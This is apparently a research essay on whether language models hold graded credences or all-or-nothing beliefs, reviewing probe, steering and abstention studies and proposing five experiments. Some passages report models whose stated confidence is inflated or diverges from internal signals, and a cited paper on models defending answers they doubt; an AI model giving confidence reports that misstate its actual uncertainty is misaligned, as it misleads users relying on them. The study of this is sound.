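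Kumaran compares this truth-only account with a two-part account, in which stated confidence is the sum of a truth signal and a decision component unrelated to whether the answer is right. The two-part account also assumes that the model abstains below a cut-off, so it predicts a gap too.

To separate the accounts, Kumaran used log-probability confidence *L* as a stand-in for the truth signal and fitted stated confidence *V* with

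V = α + βL + ε.

The residual ε is what remains of stated confidence after removing the variation it shares with log-probability. Kumaran expects ε to predict nothing on the truth-only account, and to predict abstention but not correctness on the two-part account. For the ten-step ratings, ε had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, which matches the two-part account. In the reverse analysis, what remained of log-probability after removing the variation it shared with the ratings predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

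However, Kumaran's prediction for the truth-only account doesn't follow from the account's setup. If the model compares *V* with the cut-off, and *V* includes noise, then the model is more likely to abstain when the noise lowers *V*. The noise therefore predicts abstention, and noise that affects the decision is mathematically the same as a decision component. If the noise and the truth signal contribute equally to the variation in *V*, and the model abstains on half the questions, the noise alone has an AUROC of 0.83 for abstention and 0.5 for correctness.

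The analysis counts against the explanation that noise enters only when the model writes down its rating, since such noise couldn't affect a decision made in a separate request. So the rating and the decision seem to share something that log-probability doesn't capture and that is only weakly related to truth. It could be a readiness to commit, or error in the model's own estimate of whether it is right, which then affects what the model does.

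### Is log-probability a good enough stand-in?

If log-probability missed some of the evidence about truth, the residual should still predict correctness, but the median of 0.49 suggests that it doesn't. In several cases the figure was below 0.5, meaning wrong answers tended to have higher residuals than right ones. Kumaran treats this as strong evidence against the truth-only account.

But tied ratings can produce such a reversal. On MMLU-Pro, nearly all of Gemma 4's ratings on the 0–100 scale were 100. Subtracting even a tiny multiple of log-probability from equal ratings ranks the answers in reverse order of log-probability. The residual's AUROC for correctness was 0.215, almost exactly 1 minus log-probability's own AUROC of about 0.79. The ten-step ratings also contain many ties, so their residual scores are probably too low for both abstention and correctness.

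Regressions that included both ratings and log-probability give better evidence. Either rating typically added only about 2% of the explained variation in correctness, while log-probability alone added 42% to 87%. Log-probability therefore seems a reasonable stand-in in the models that didn't write out their reasoning, but it is a poor one in reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them.

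### Commit-readiness in Gemma

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had already shown that steering a model's confidence can change how often it abstains. Kumaran used probes on the activations at the token just after the answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, and another predicted whether its answer was right. In Gemma 4, on 2,000 SimpleQA questions, the decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 and the correctness probe 0.66. All three confidence measures combined predicted the decision with an AUROC of only about 0.82. Kumaran calls the internal state that the decision probe detects "commit-readiness".

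The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.01. Gemma 4 abstained on 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones, so its decisions to abstain were almost unrelated to truth in this test. The right angle is less informative as a result, since one would expect separate directions for two nearly unrelated things.

The decision probe's readings formed two peaks 3.06 standard deviations apart, and the smaller peak contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the abstention rate of 15.3%. If confidence were a smooth scale with a cut-off, the readings needn't dip at the cut-off, so the two peaks look more like an all-or-nothing state. The gap between them may be smaller than reported, though. Two normal distributions that far apart would give an AUROC of about 0.98, but the probe scored only 0.94 on questions outside its training set. If Kumaran's plot includes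 the training questions, overfitting may have pushed the peaks apart. In Gemma 3 the peaks were 2.19 standard deviations apart, which fits that probe's AUROC of 0.95 much better.

Kumaran also tried the decision probe at the last token of the question, where its AUROC was 0.68, and concludes that commit-readiness largely forms after the model has answered. But the answer options come between the question and the answer. The abstention prompt told the model to abstain if it saw no clearly correct option, and the model could have detected that no option looked clearly correct before it chose one.

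To test causation, Kumaran took the direction that separates high from low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the corresponding log-probability direction. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remainder made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Steering along the log-probability direction, with the stated-confidence part removed, also changed how often the model abstained. Kumaran added the vectors at the end of the abstention prompt, so the experiment shows that both directions can influence the decision, but not that the state just after the answer causes it.

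### When does the model work out its confidence?

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B does most of its assessment of an answer before it is asked for a confidence rating. The model evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result at the next token (a line break), and retrieves it when it has to give a rating. A transformer's computation at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so the result stored at the line break can't depend on the later request for a rating.

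Several experiments support this:

- Steering at the line break changed the rating, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt worked too, but in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break did nothing.
- When the researchers scrambled the answer's activations, the rating collapsed. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone brought it partly back.
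- Copying the line-break activation from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copies between two high-confidence questions had no such effect.
- With a short prompt, preventing the last token from reading the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Preventing it from reading the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

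Measures based on log-probability explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activation that had produced the answer's first token didn't affect the rating. Stated confidence therefore seems to come from re-evaluating the finished answer rather than from how strongly the model favoured it. That re-evaluation could assess whether the answer is true or whether to stand by it, so the result fits both of Kumaran's accounts.

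### Habit and faulty readout

A model's stated confidence is probably partly habit. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that answered 16% to 29% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly stated confidence that averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced part of this inflation in two models with 3 billion parameters. They took wrong answers to which the models had given high confidence ratings, replaced them with the correct answers, and studied the cases where this lowered the rating. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for the difference. Removing fewer than 1% of the network connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' bias toward high ratings over low ones.

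This is compatible with the stored evaluation, because the state at the line break could determine which answers get higher ratings while later components raise all of them. But a habit that raises every rating equally can't explain the decision–truth gap, because AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. To explain the gap, a habit would have to vary from question to question and affect abstention too. Training could produce such a habit, for instance by rewarding a cautious tone and frequent refusals on the same topics.

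Miao and Ungar (2026) offer another explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. Models may have good information about their accuracy but fail to express it in their stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe explained 55% of the variation in how often the model got a question right, and another explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine below 0.04. A failure of this kind can make ratings track truth badly even if they don't reflect commitment. This explains why the ratings in Kumaran's study track truth badly, but not why they predict abstention as well as they do.

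Miao and Ungar's results are also a reason not to rely much on such cosines. When they found the directions by subtracting averages instead, the cosine was 0.26 at one layer. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply.

### Four signals in one dialogue

In *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), four measures of confidence moved in different directions during the same short conversations. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and then received a follow-up message from a user. Tran recorded the model's stated confidence, the likelihood of its answer's tokens, P(True) (the probability that the model calls its own answer true when asked), and the output of a probe trained to predict whether first answers were correct and then left unchanged. The table gives the average change after each message.

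| User's message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Accuracy rose from about 60% to 85% after the user supplied the right answer, but stated confidence fell. When the user only asked again, 81 answers were wrong both times. The probe's output for these answers rose by 0.38, as if the model had become more likely to be right, while P(True) hardly changed. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, not whether that answer is true.

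This result does not generalize well. The probe had scored questions from its own training set. When Tran tested it on new questions, its score still rose clearly on persistent errors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, but not consistently in four other models. Stated confidence fell after all four messages only in Qwen2.5-7B. Neither of Tran's two preregistered hypotheses met its target, and the comparison of the four measures is exploratory.

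Contrary to Tran's argument, measures that disagree like this could all be estimates of one underlying confidence if each has its own source of error. For example, repeating an answer makes its words easier to predict, so likelihood could rise even if the model's credence stayed the same. Researchers therefore shouldn't substitute one measure for another, but the disagreement doesn't show that a model has several attitudes.

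A model can repeat an answer when asked again without being ready, in Kumaran's terms, to commit to it. When Tran let Qwen2.5-7B abstain, it abstained on 94% of the errors it had just repeated and on 62% of the answers that had stayed right.

### A belief beside a credence?

A dualist could take log-probability as the sign of a credence and commit-readiness as a belief. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) gives the claim about credence some independent support. Models made judgments about images, such as which of two patches had more contrast, and the researchers controlled how difficult the images were. If a model chooses by comparing noisy, graded evidence with a boundary, stronger evidence should make it more confident when it is right and less confident when it is wrong, because an error on an easy image happens only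 when noise pushes the evidence just past the boundary. With noise of standard deviation 1, raising the strength of the evidence from 0 to 2 changes its average distance from the boundary from 0.80 to 2.06 for right choices and to 0.37 for wrong ones.

The difference between the two answers' scores showed this pattern in all three image tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, and in the other models tested. The pattern didn't fully appear in more complex visual reasoning. Judging contrast is also very different from judging claims about botanists, but the results suggest that answer scores can carry graded evidence.

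The case for a separate belief state is weaker. A credence is supposed to guide action, and it can be wrong. Someone who overrates their memory for schools will be too confident about the botanist and will also answer when they should pass. Their credence predicts their decisions better than it predicts the truth, but we wouldn't infer from this that they have a second attitude. Kumaran agrees that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. So a single graded self-evaluation, separate from token probability and often mistaken, would explain the behavioural results about as well as dualism does.

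A purely graded account has more trouble explaining the two peaks in Gemma's activations, which are the best evidence here for a separate all-or-nothing state. But that state may be a general tendency to abstain, triggered by an unfamiliar name or an unconvincing list of options. Removing the warning from the prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, so its decisions to abstain depend heavily on how cautious it has been asked to be. A warning shouldn't change the model's beliefs about the answers that much, unless the threshold for belief depends on the stakes.

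*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tries to separate the two attitudes by asking models how confident they are in an answer's truth and, separately, in defending it. Both replies are self-reports, so the same habits may shape both. How a model uses the answer in other tasks would be better evidence of belief. Someone who believes that the botanist went to school in Sydney will say so in a quiz, but will also put it in a biography and look for records in the school's archive. Kumaran tested only whether models would pass an answer on to a user, and a model could learn when to do that without having any beliefs about the botanist.

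## Which experiments would separate graded credence from thresholded belief?

A model that believes a claim should rely on it in many tasks, and a model with a credence should respond to small changes in how well the evidence supports the claim. Five experiments could together test for both. They concern the graded number *x* and the discrete state *s* (accepted, rejected or undecided) that define the four hypotheses. To read *x*, researchers need a probe fitted on other material, preferably to graded strengths of evidence, because training on true/false labels can push readings towards the extremes. To read *s*, they could start with a probe like the one that showed two peaks in Gemma 4's activations.

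### Drawing balls from an urn

Suppose there are two urns, one with 70% red balls and 30% white, the other with 30% red and 70% white. Someone picks an urn by tossing a fair coin, then draws balls from it one at a time, putting each ball back before drawing the next. The claim is that this urn is mostly red. After *r* red balls and *w* white ones, the odds in favour of the claim are

(0.7/0.3)^(r − w).

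Each red ball therefore adds ln(7/3), or about 0.85, to the log-odds, and each white ball subtracts the same amount. When red balls outnumber white by one, two, three and four, the right credence is 0.70, 0.84, 0.93 and 0.97 respectively.

Researchers would tell the model about one ball at a time, read *x* after each using the probe's score before σ, and plot every sequence separately. If the model has only graded confidence, the reading should rise by about the same amount with each extra red ball. If it has only discrete states, the reading should stay flat, jump when the model accepts the claim, and then stay flat again. Under the graded-then-thresholded hypothesis, one reading should rise steadily and another, probably in later layers, should jump when the first passes a fixed level. The dual hypothesis also allows for both patterns, but the jump could come at different levels of *x*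 in different stories.

The main confound is that the probe may be reading a count of balls instead of credence. Three red balls and no white ones support the claim as well as eight red and five white, so a probe that gives different readings for these isn't measuring credence. A probe that gives the same reading could still be tracking the lead of red over white without the model having any confidence in the claim. Changing the urns to 60:40 helps test for this, because each ball then shifts the log-odds by only ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If the probe measures credence, a lead of two should then give about the same reading as a lead of one with the original urns.

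A flat stretch in the urn experiment could also come from the layout of the text or the question asked. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models records of coin tosses followed by new tosses. When sixteen new tosses continued the same line as the old ones, they had little or no effect on the probability that three models gave to heads on the next toss. The models responded much more when the new tosses had their own line. Llama-3.1-8B's answers also depended on the question. Its next-toss probabilities followed a record of 64 tosses fairly closely, with a slope of 0.74 (1 would be perfect), but its estimate of how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads had a slope of only 0.02.

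The closest published experiment is in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with about 4,000 parameters, on groups of three symbols. The symbols stood for a cause and its two effects, in random order. Each effect matched the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the group. At 0.7, seeing one effect should shift the log-odds of the cause by 0.85, like one ball from the urn, and seeing two matching effects should shift them by 1.69.

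After the attention layer, the activations took only three positions along the direction that tracked the cause: for, against and balanced. Two matching effects put the activations in about the same position as one effect did, so a probe of this direction would have shown an all-or-nothing state. But the rest of the activation vector was shorter after two effects, so the final rescaling to a standard length amplified the signal more. This brought the output close to the right log-odds. Researchers should therefore check several layers and the output before concluding that a model has no graded confidence.

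Larger models can respond surprisingly weakly to evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures belief changes in decibans, where an increase of ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten.

After 16 pieces of evidence, Qwen3 had moved the most towards the truth, by an average of 4.37 decibans, and Claude Opus 5 the least, by 1.39. One ball drawn from the urn provides 3.7 decibans of evidence. These averages can't show whether a model's confidence jumped in any single case.

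In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked single responses, using probes trained to predict a reasoning model's final answer from its activations partway through its reasoning. The probes' average accuracy rose gradually on hard science questions, but single responses could look different. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to easier questions, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last. In another response, to a question about Python, the probe switched answers around the time the model identified that the question was about a newer version of the language. These probes estimate which answer the model will give, so a high reading needn't mean that the model is confident the answer is true.

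### A precedent: neurons that ramp or step

Neuroscientists have argued for more than a decade over the same two patterns in neurons of the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the brain involved in planning eye movements. The average activity of these neurons ramps while monkeys judge moving dots. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) fitted two models to each of 40 such neurons, one in which the firing rate drifts up or down as evidence accumulates and one in which it jumps once, at a random time. The stepping model fitted 31 of the neurons better, and the inferred steps predicted the monkeys' choices better than spike counts did. The researchers noted that many neurons stepping at different times could still produce a gradual rise across the population.

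Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, objected that the comparison was biased. The stepping model could place its jump at any time, but the ramping model had to start at a fixed time, even though the monkeys probably gathered evidence during only part of each trial. They also pointed to experiments much like the urn, in which monkeys saw a series of shapes that each carried a known amount of evidence, and the neurons responded in a graded way to each shape. If each neuron had stepped only once, later shapes should have had less effect on average, because more neurons would already have stepped, but this didn't happen. Kira, Yang and Shadlen (2015) had found that neurons in this area roughly add up such evidence in log-odds until it reaches a positive or negative limit.

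Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* that these objections concerned extrapolations their report hadn't made. Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, gave the ramping model a more flexible link between accumulated evidence and firing rate. This version accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model, but in many of those neurons the fitted ramp was so noisy that it was hard to distinguish from a series of jumps.

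Recording many neurons at once helped more than refining the models. In the recordings by Steinemann and colleagues, the variance of the combined signal grew over time, as it does in a random walk. The urn allows a similar check. If the urn is mostly red, the variance of the lead after *n* balls is 0.84*n*, or 3.4 after four balls and 13.4 after sixteen. The variance of a graded reading should keep growing in proportion to *n*, but the variance of a reading that jumps once per sequence should level off when most sequences have jumped.

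*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* compared the parietal area with the superior colliculus, which helps control eye movements. Average activity in the two was similar, but the colliculus produced a large burst about 150 milliseconds before the eyes moved. This resembles the graded-then-thresholded hypothesis, with one area accumulating evidence and another signalling that the evidence has reached a threshold.

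Researchers could also borrow a design from *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*. In that study, monkeys first looked at a neutral target to stop the dots, and only later reported which way the dots had moved. A language model could likewise choose whether to see another ball or stop, and be asked which urn it is only after stopping. If the model has an internal state that marks the question as settled, that state should appear when it stops.

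Researchers should first run their analysis on simulated graded and thresholded data, whatever design they use. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* found that about half of single trials looked like ramps and half like steps. It also cites evidence that different ways of sampling simulated data can reverse the classification.

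### Shifting confidence without changing the answer

Even a perfectly steady reading wouldn't show that the model uses its confidence. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) reports that probes could decode a model's beliefs and, less precisely, the size of its latest update, but couldn't show whether these beliefs caused its predictions. To test whether they do, researchers have to change *x*.

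Researchers could take claims that a model firmly calls true and shift its activations along the confidence direction, by amounts small enough that it still calls them true. They could then offer the model a choice between a ticket worth 100 points if the claim is true and a fixed number of points. If the model has graded credence, raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 should raise the smallest number of points the model would accept instead of the ticket from 80 to 90. They could also ask the model for a sentence about the claim and check it for hedges such as "probably".

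The graded-only hypothesis predicts that bets and hedges will change even though the answer doesn't. The categorical-only hypothesis predicts that neither will change until the shift moves the model into another state. A graded-then-thresholded model's bets might change with *x*, but it might not start or stop using the claim as a premise until *x* crosses the cut-off. A dual model might not do so even then, because *s* doesn't depend on *x* alone.

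The main confound is that the shift may change the model's words without changing its confidence, for instance by making it prefer large numbers. Researchers can check this by also selling insurance that pays 100 points if the claim is false. Greater confidence should raise the price of the ticket but lower the price of the insurance, in this example from 20 points to 10.

Bets are also an odd thing to offer a language model because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, it can't receive the money and might not care about it. They describe a simpler bet, in which someone chooses between a prize if one claim is true and the same prize if another is. The choice shows which claim the person finds more likely, whatever the prize is worth to them. A model could choose between a prize if the botanist went to school in Sydney and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn in which 85% of the balls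 are red is red. The model would still have to play along with the bet.

Mohammadpour and Franke intervened similarly on their small transformers. They shifted activations along the direction that tracked the cause, and the predictions for both the cause and an unseen effect moved roughly as Bayes's rule requires. For example, if effects match the cause 70% of the time, raising the probability of the cause from 0.70 to 0.84 should raise the probability of the unseen effect from 0.58 to 0.64. Although ordinary inputs had produced only three positions along this direction, the later layers didn't round the shifted activations to one of the three.

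In larger models, a shift can produce the right prediction without a normal belief. Li and colleagues steered activations at the end of a record of coin tosses, so that two models with 8 billion parameters predicted the next toss as if they had seen a different record. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the steering effect remained in one model and 24% in the other, whereas 42% and 43% of a real record's effect remained. A neutral passage of the same length didn't remove the steering effect. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the steered prediction lasted at least as well as a natural one when the researchers steered at sixteen positions. Steering also hardly changed the two smaller models' stated estimates, so bets and hedges might also respond differently from predictions. Researchers should therefore add new evidence after each shift and check that the model updates as it normally would.

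### Finding each question's switching point

A third experiment varies the stakes without changing the activations. For each question, researchers would raise the penalty for a wrong answer and record when the model stops answering. If a right answer earns one point and the penalty is 1, 4, 19 or 99 points, the model should answer only if its confidence is at least 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 or 0.99, respectively. Repeating this with many paraphrases of each question gives the average penalty at which the model stops answering, with a margin of error.

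The argument from movable thresholds implies that a model with three states can have at most three distinct switching points, so finding four would show that the model has at least four levels of confidence.

The count is a lower bound, because measurement error can hide differences between levels. Suppose the switching points lie between 0.5 and 0.99, a range of 4.6 in log-odds, and each has a standard error of 0.3. If we require two points to differ by three standard errors of the difference, or about 1.27, before counting them as distinct, at most four fit in the range. Using four times as many paraphrases would halve the standard error and let eight fit.

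The graded-only hypothesis predicts that the number of distinct points keeps growing as measurement improves, and the categorical-only hypothesis predicts that it stops at three or fewer. The other two hypotheses allow either result, depending on whether *x* or *s* guides these decisions.

The main confound is that a model's switching point may vary for reasons unrelated to confidence. For instance, the model might give more cautious answers about medicine than about films. Researchers can avoid this by inventing facts and assigning the evidence at random, so that the same question comes with a rumour in one run and a school register in another. They should also ask for free answers instead of multiple choice.

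*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) offers a useful way to analyse the results. Players in its game sample four cues to find the biased one, and a model fitted to their behaviour separates how they accumulate evidence from how they turn beliefs into choices. A player who always picks the cue most likely to be biased could have the same beliefs as one who chooses nearly at random. Likewise, a language model with finely graded confidence might have blurred switching points because its choices are erratic.

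### Equal confidence from different evidence

To separate high credence from belief, researchers need to vary a model's reasons for a claim while keeping its confidence the same. Suppose the claim is that parcel 37 arrived. In one version, 5 of 100 parcels went missing and nobody knows which. In another, a fairly reliable clerk remembers delivering parcel 37. In a third, the model would rely on its own recall, after training on documents that mention the delivery. Researchers would adjust the details until the model's bets and the readings of *x* matched across versions, then give the model tasks that involve the claim, such as writing a delivery report or deciding whether to close the customer's file.

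A model with only graded confidence should treat the matched versions alike when the stakes are the same. A model that thresholds its graded confidence should also be in the same state for all of them. A dual model might accept the claim when it comes from the clerk but stay undecided when the claim rests on the statistics, as in the stolen phone case.

A model with only discrete states could imitate the dual result. It might accept that parcel 37 is 95% likely to have arrived, use that percentage to set its bets, and remain undecided about whether the parcel did arrive. Researchers should also test claims about probability, such as "it is 70% likely that the parcel arrived", both with stated percentages and with vague evidence. They could shift the model's confidence that the parcel arrived and see whether its view of the probability claim changes too. If a credence of 0.7 just is a belief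 that something is 70% likely, changing either one should always change the other.

Jackson suggests a related test for people, because each reductive view implies that belief and credence always occur together. If credences are beliefs about probability, anyone with a credence should have the matching belief. But people may fail to report an attitude because introspection is hard, and a model's reports can fail too. A small model that responds to evidence but can't use words such as "likely" would resemble the children and animals discussed in the philosophical debate.

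The main confound is that two beliefs with the same probability can rest on different amounts of evidence. Suppose two people start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. If one sees one head in two tosses and the other sees 20 heads in 40, both should give the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads. After one more head, the first should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. Similarly, the parcel statistics might make a model's confidence more or less firm than the clerk's testimony does, even if *s* is the same for both.

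Li and colleagues show that wording alone can have such an effect. They measured the weight of a model's existing belief as the number of new tosses that would count equally. For an ideal reasoner, a belief based on 64 tosses has a weight of 64, whether the reasoner read them one by one or saw only the totals. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the weight was 20 to 53 after a full record and 9 to 151 after a summary. In six models, they also compared records and summaries that had produced matching estimates. In five of those models, sixteen new tosses moved one estimate 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. When three models wrote out the totals before answering, the weight was 58 to 67 in either format.

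Researchers should write each kind of evidence in several formats, because a difference between the effects of statistics and testimony on the model would be informative only if it were larger than the differences between formats of the same evidence. They should also keep the topic fixed. Jackson describes preliminary studies in which people were more likely to use probabilistic terms for someone's belief about a matter of fact, and all-or-nothing terms for a religious belief. A model could learn this pattern from human text.

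### Joining claims with "and"

The last experiment tests whether a model that accepts several claims also accepts their conjunction. Suppose a different clerk reports on each parcel, and the model has a credence of 0.95 in each report. If the reports are independent, its credence that all are true should be 0.90 for two, 0.77 for five and 0.60 for ten. Researchers would read *x* for the conjunction and ask the model to bet on it. In a separate task, they would check whether the model reasons from the conjunction, for instance by telling a manager that the whole order has arrived.

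A graded-only model should become less willing to rely on the conjunction as its confidence falls, unless the task sets a cut-off. A graded-then-thresholded model with a cut-off of 0.8 should accept conjunctions of up to four reports (0.81) but not of five (0.77). A dual model could keep accepting the conjunction even as its confidence falls. It might tell the manager that all ten parcels have arrived but bet as if the chance were 0.60.

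The categorical-only hypothesis predicts that whether the model accepts the conjunction depends only on its belief state for each individual claim. Replacing ten accepted reports at 0.95 with ten at 0.999 should therefore make no difference, although the correct credence in the conjunction would rise from 0.60 to 0.99. The hypothesis doesn't guarantee that the model will accept the conjunction, because a model with discrete beliefs can reason badly.

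Dietrich suggests that categorical beliefs might serve reasoning while graded ones serve decisions, which is a good reason to measure them with different tasks. Given the impossibility theorem, if a model has coherent credences and believes "A and B" whenever it believes A and B separately, that would suggest its beliefs don't come from applying a threshold below 1 to its credence in each claim. A finite set of parcels can support this conclusion but not prove it, because the theorem covers every coherent set of credences an agent might have.

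Dietrich also notes that ranking theory, which grades beliefs without probabilities, avoids the theorem. In ranking theory, a conjunction is believed as firmly as its weakest part. A model that worked this way could apply a simple threshold to *x* and still accept every conjunction of accepted claims. Researchers should therefore check whether *x* falls with each added report or stays at the level of the weakest report.

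The main confound is length. A probe's output may differ between ten reports and two because the text is longer, and a model may agree with long lists of plausible claims. One control is to add certainties such as "2 + 2 = 4", which lengthen the text without adding doubt. Another is to say that all ten reports come from one clerk, who is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them, so the right credence in the conjunction stays at 0.95.

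### What would refute each hypothesis?

The table assumes that researchers have dealt with the confounds and that the prompt doesn't set its own cut-off, except in the experiment on switching points.

| Experiment | Graded-only | Categorical-only | Graded-then-thresholded | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn | Steady rise | Flat, jump, flat | Steady *x*; *s* jumps at a fixed level of *x* | Steady *x*; *s* can jump at different levels |
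| Shifted confidence | Bets and hedges change | No change within a state | Responses based on *x* change; *s* changes at the cut-off | Responses based on *x* change; *s* may stay the same past the cut-off |
| Switching points | Many | Three at most | Many if *x* guides the choice; otherwise three at most | Many if *x* guides the choice; otherwise three at most |
| Equal confidence | Same behaviour | Same behaviour if *s* is the same | Same *s* | *s* can differ |
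| Conjunctions | Reliance falls with confidence | Only the states of the parts matter | Acceptance ends at the cut-off | Acceptance can survive as confidence falls |

The graded-only hypothesis would be false of a model if changing a discrete state changed the model's behaviour while *x* and the stakes stayed the same. A jump in the readings isn't enough, because the state that jumps might not affect the model's behaviour. The categorical-only hypothesis would be false if the model had four or more reliable switching points, or if its bets changed when researchers shifted *x* within a state, provided the model isn't using discrete beliefs about probability instead.

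Researchers could refute the graded-then-thresholded hypothesis by finding two claims with the same *x* and the same stakes but different values of *s*, or by pushing *x* across the cut-off and finding that *s* doesn't change. Dualism is the hardest to refute. It would be less plausible if *s* followed *x* in every intervention and never differed between claims with the same *x*, but a dualist could always reply that the researchers hadn't found the right *s*.

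All five experiments could fail to separate some pairs of hypotheses. A model with only discrete states still has to keep track of the balls to tell when to accept that the urn is mostly red. If this running total affects behaviour only by changing *s*, the categorical-only and graded-then-thresholded hypotheses describe the same mechanism and differ only in whether the total counts as a credence.

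A similar problem arises for the graded-only and graded-then-thresholded hypotheses if the model's cut-off moves with the stakes. If the cut-off is always exactly where the best policy would switch, *x* and the stakes fully determine *s*. Researchers might find a separate component that carries the verdict, but it could equally represent a belief or a decision about the current task.

If every intervention on *x* also changes the evidence that *s* depends on, *s* would change along with *x* under both the graded-then-thresholded and dual hypotheses, so researchers couldn't separate the two. They also can't measure all the other credences that *s* might depend on under Leitgeb's theory.

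No experiment can distinguish a continuous scale from one with enough small steps. Many models store activations as 16-bit numbers, which can take at most 65,536 values, so even a graded state has a limited number of levels. The experiments can show that a model uses more than three levels, and roughly how small the steps between them are.
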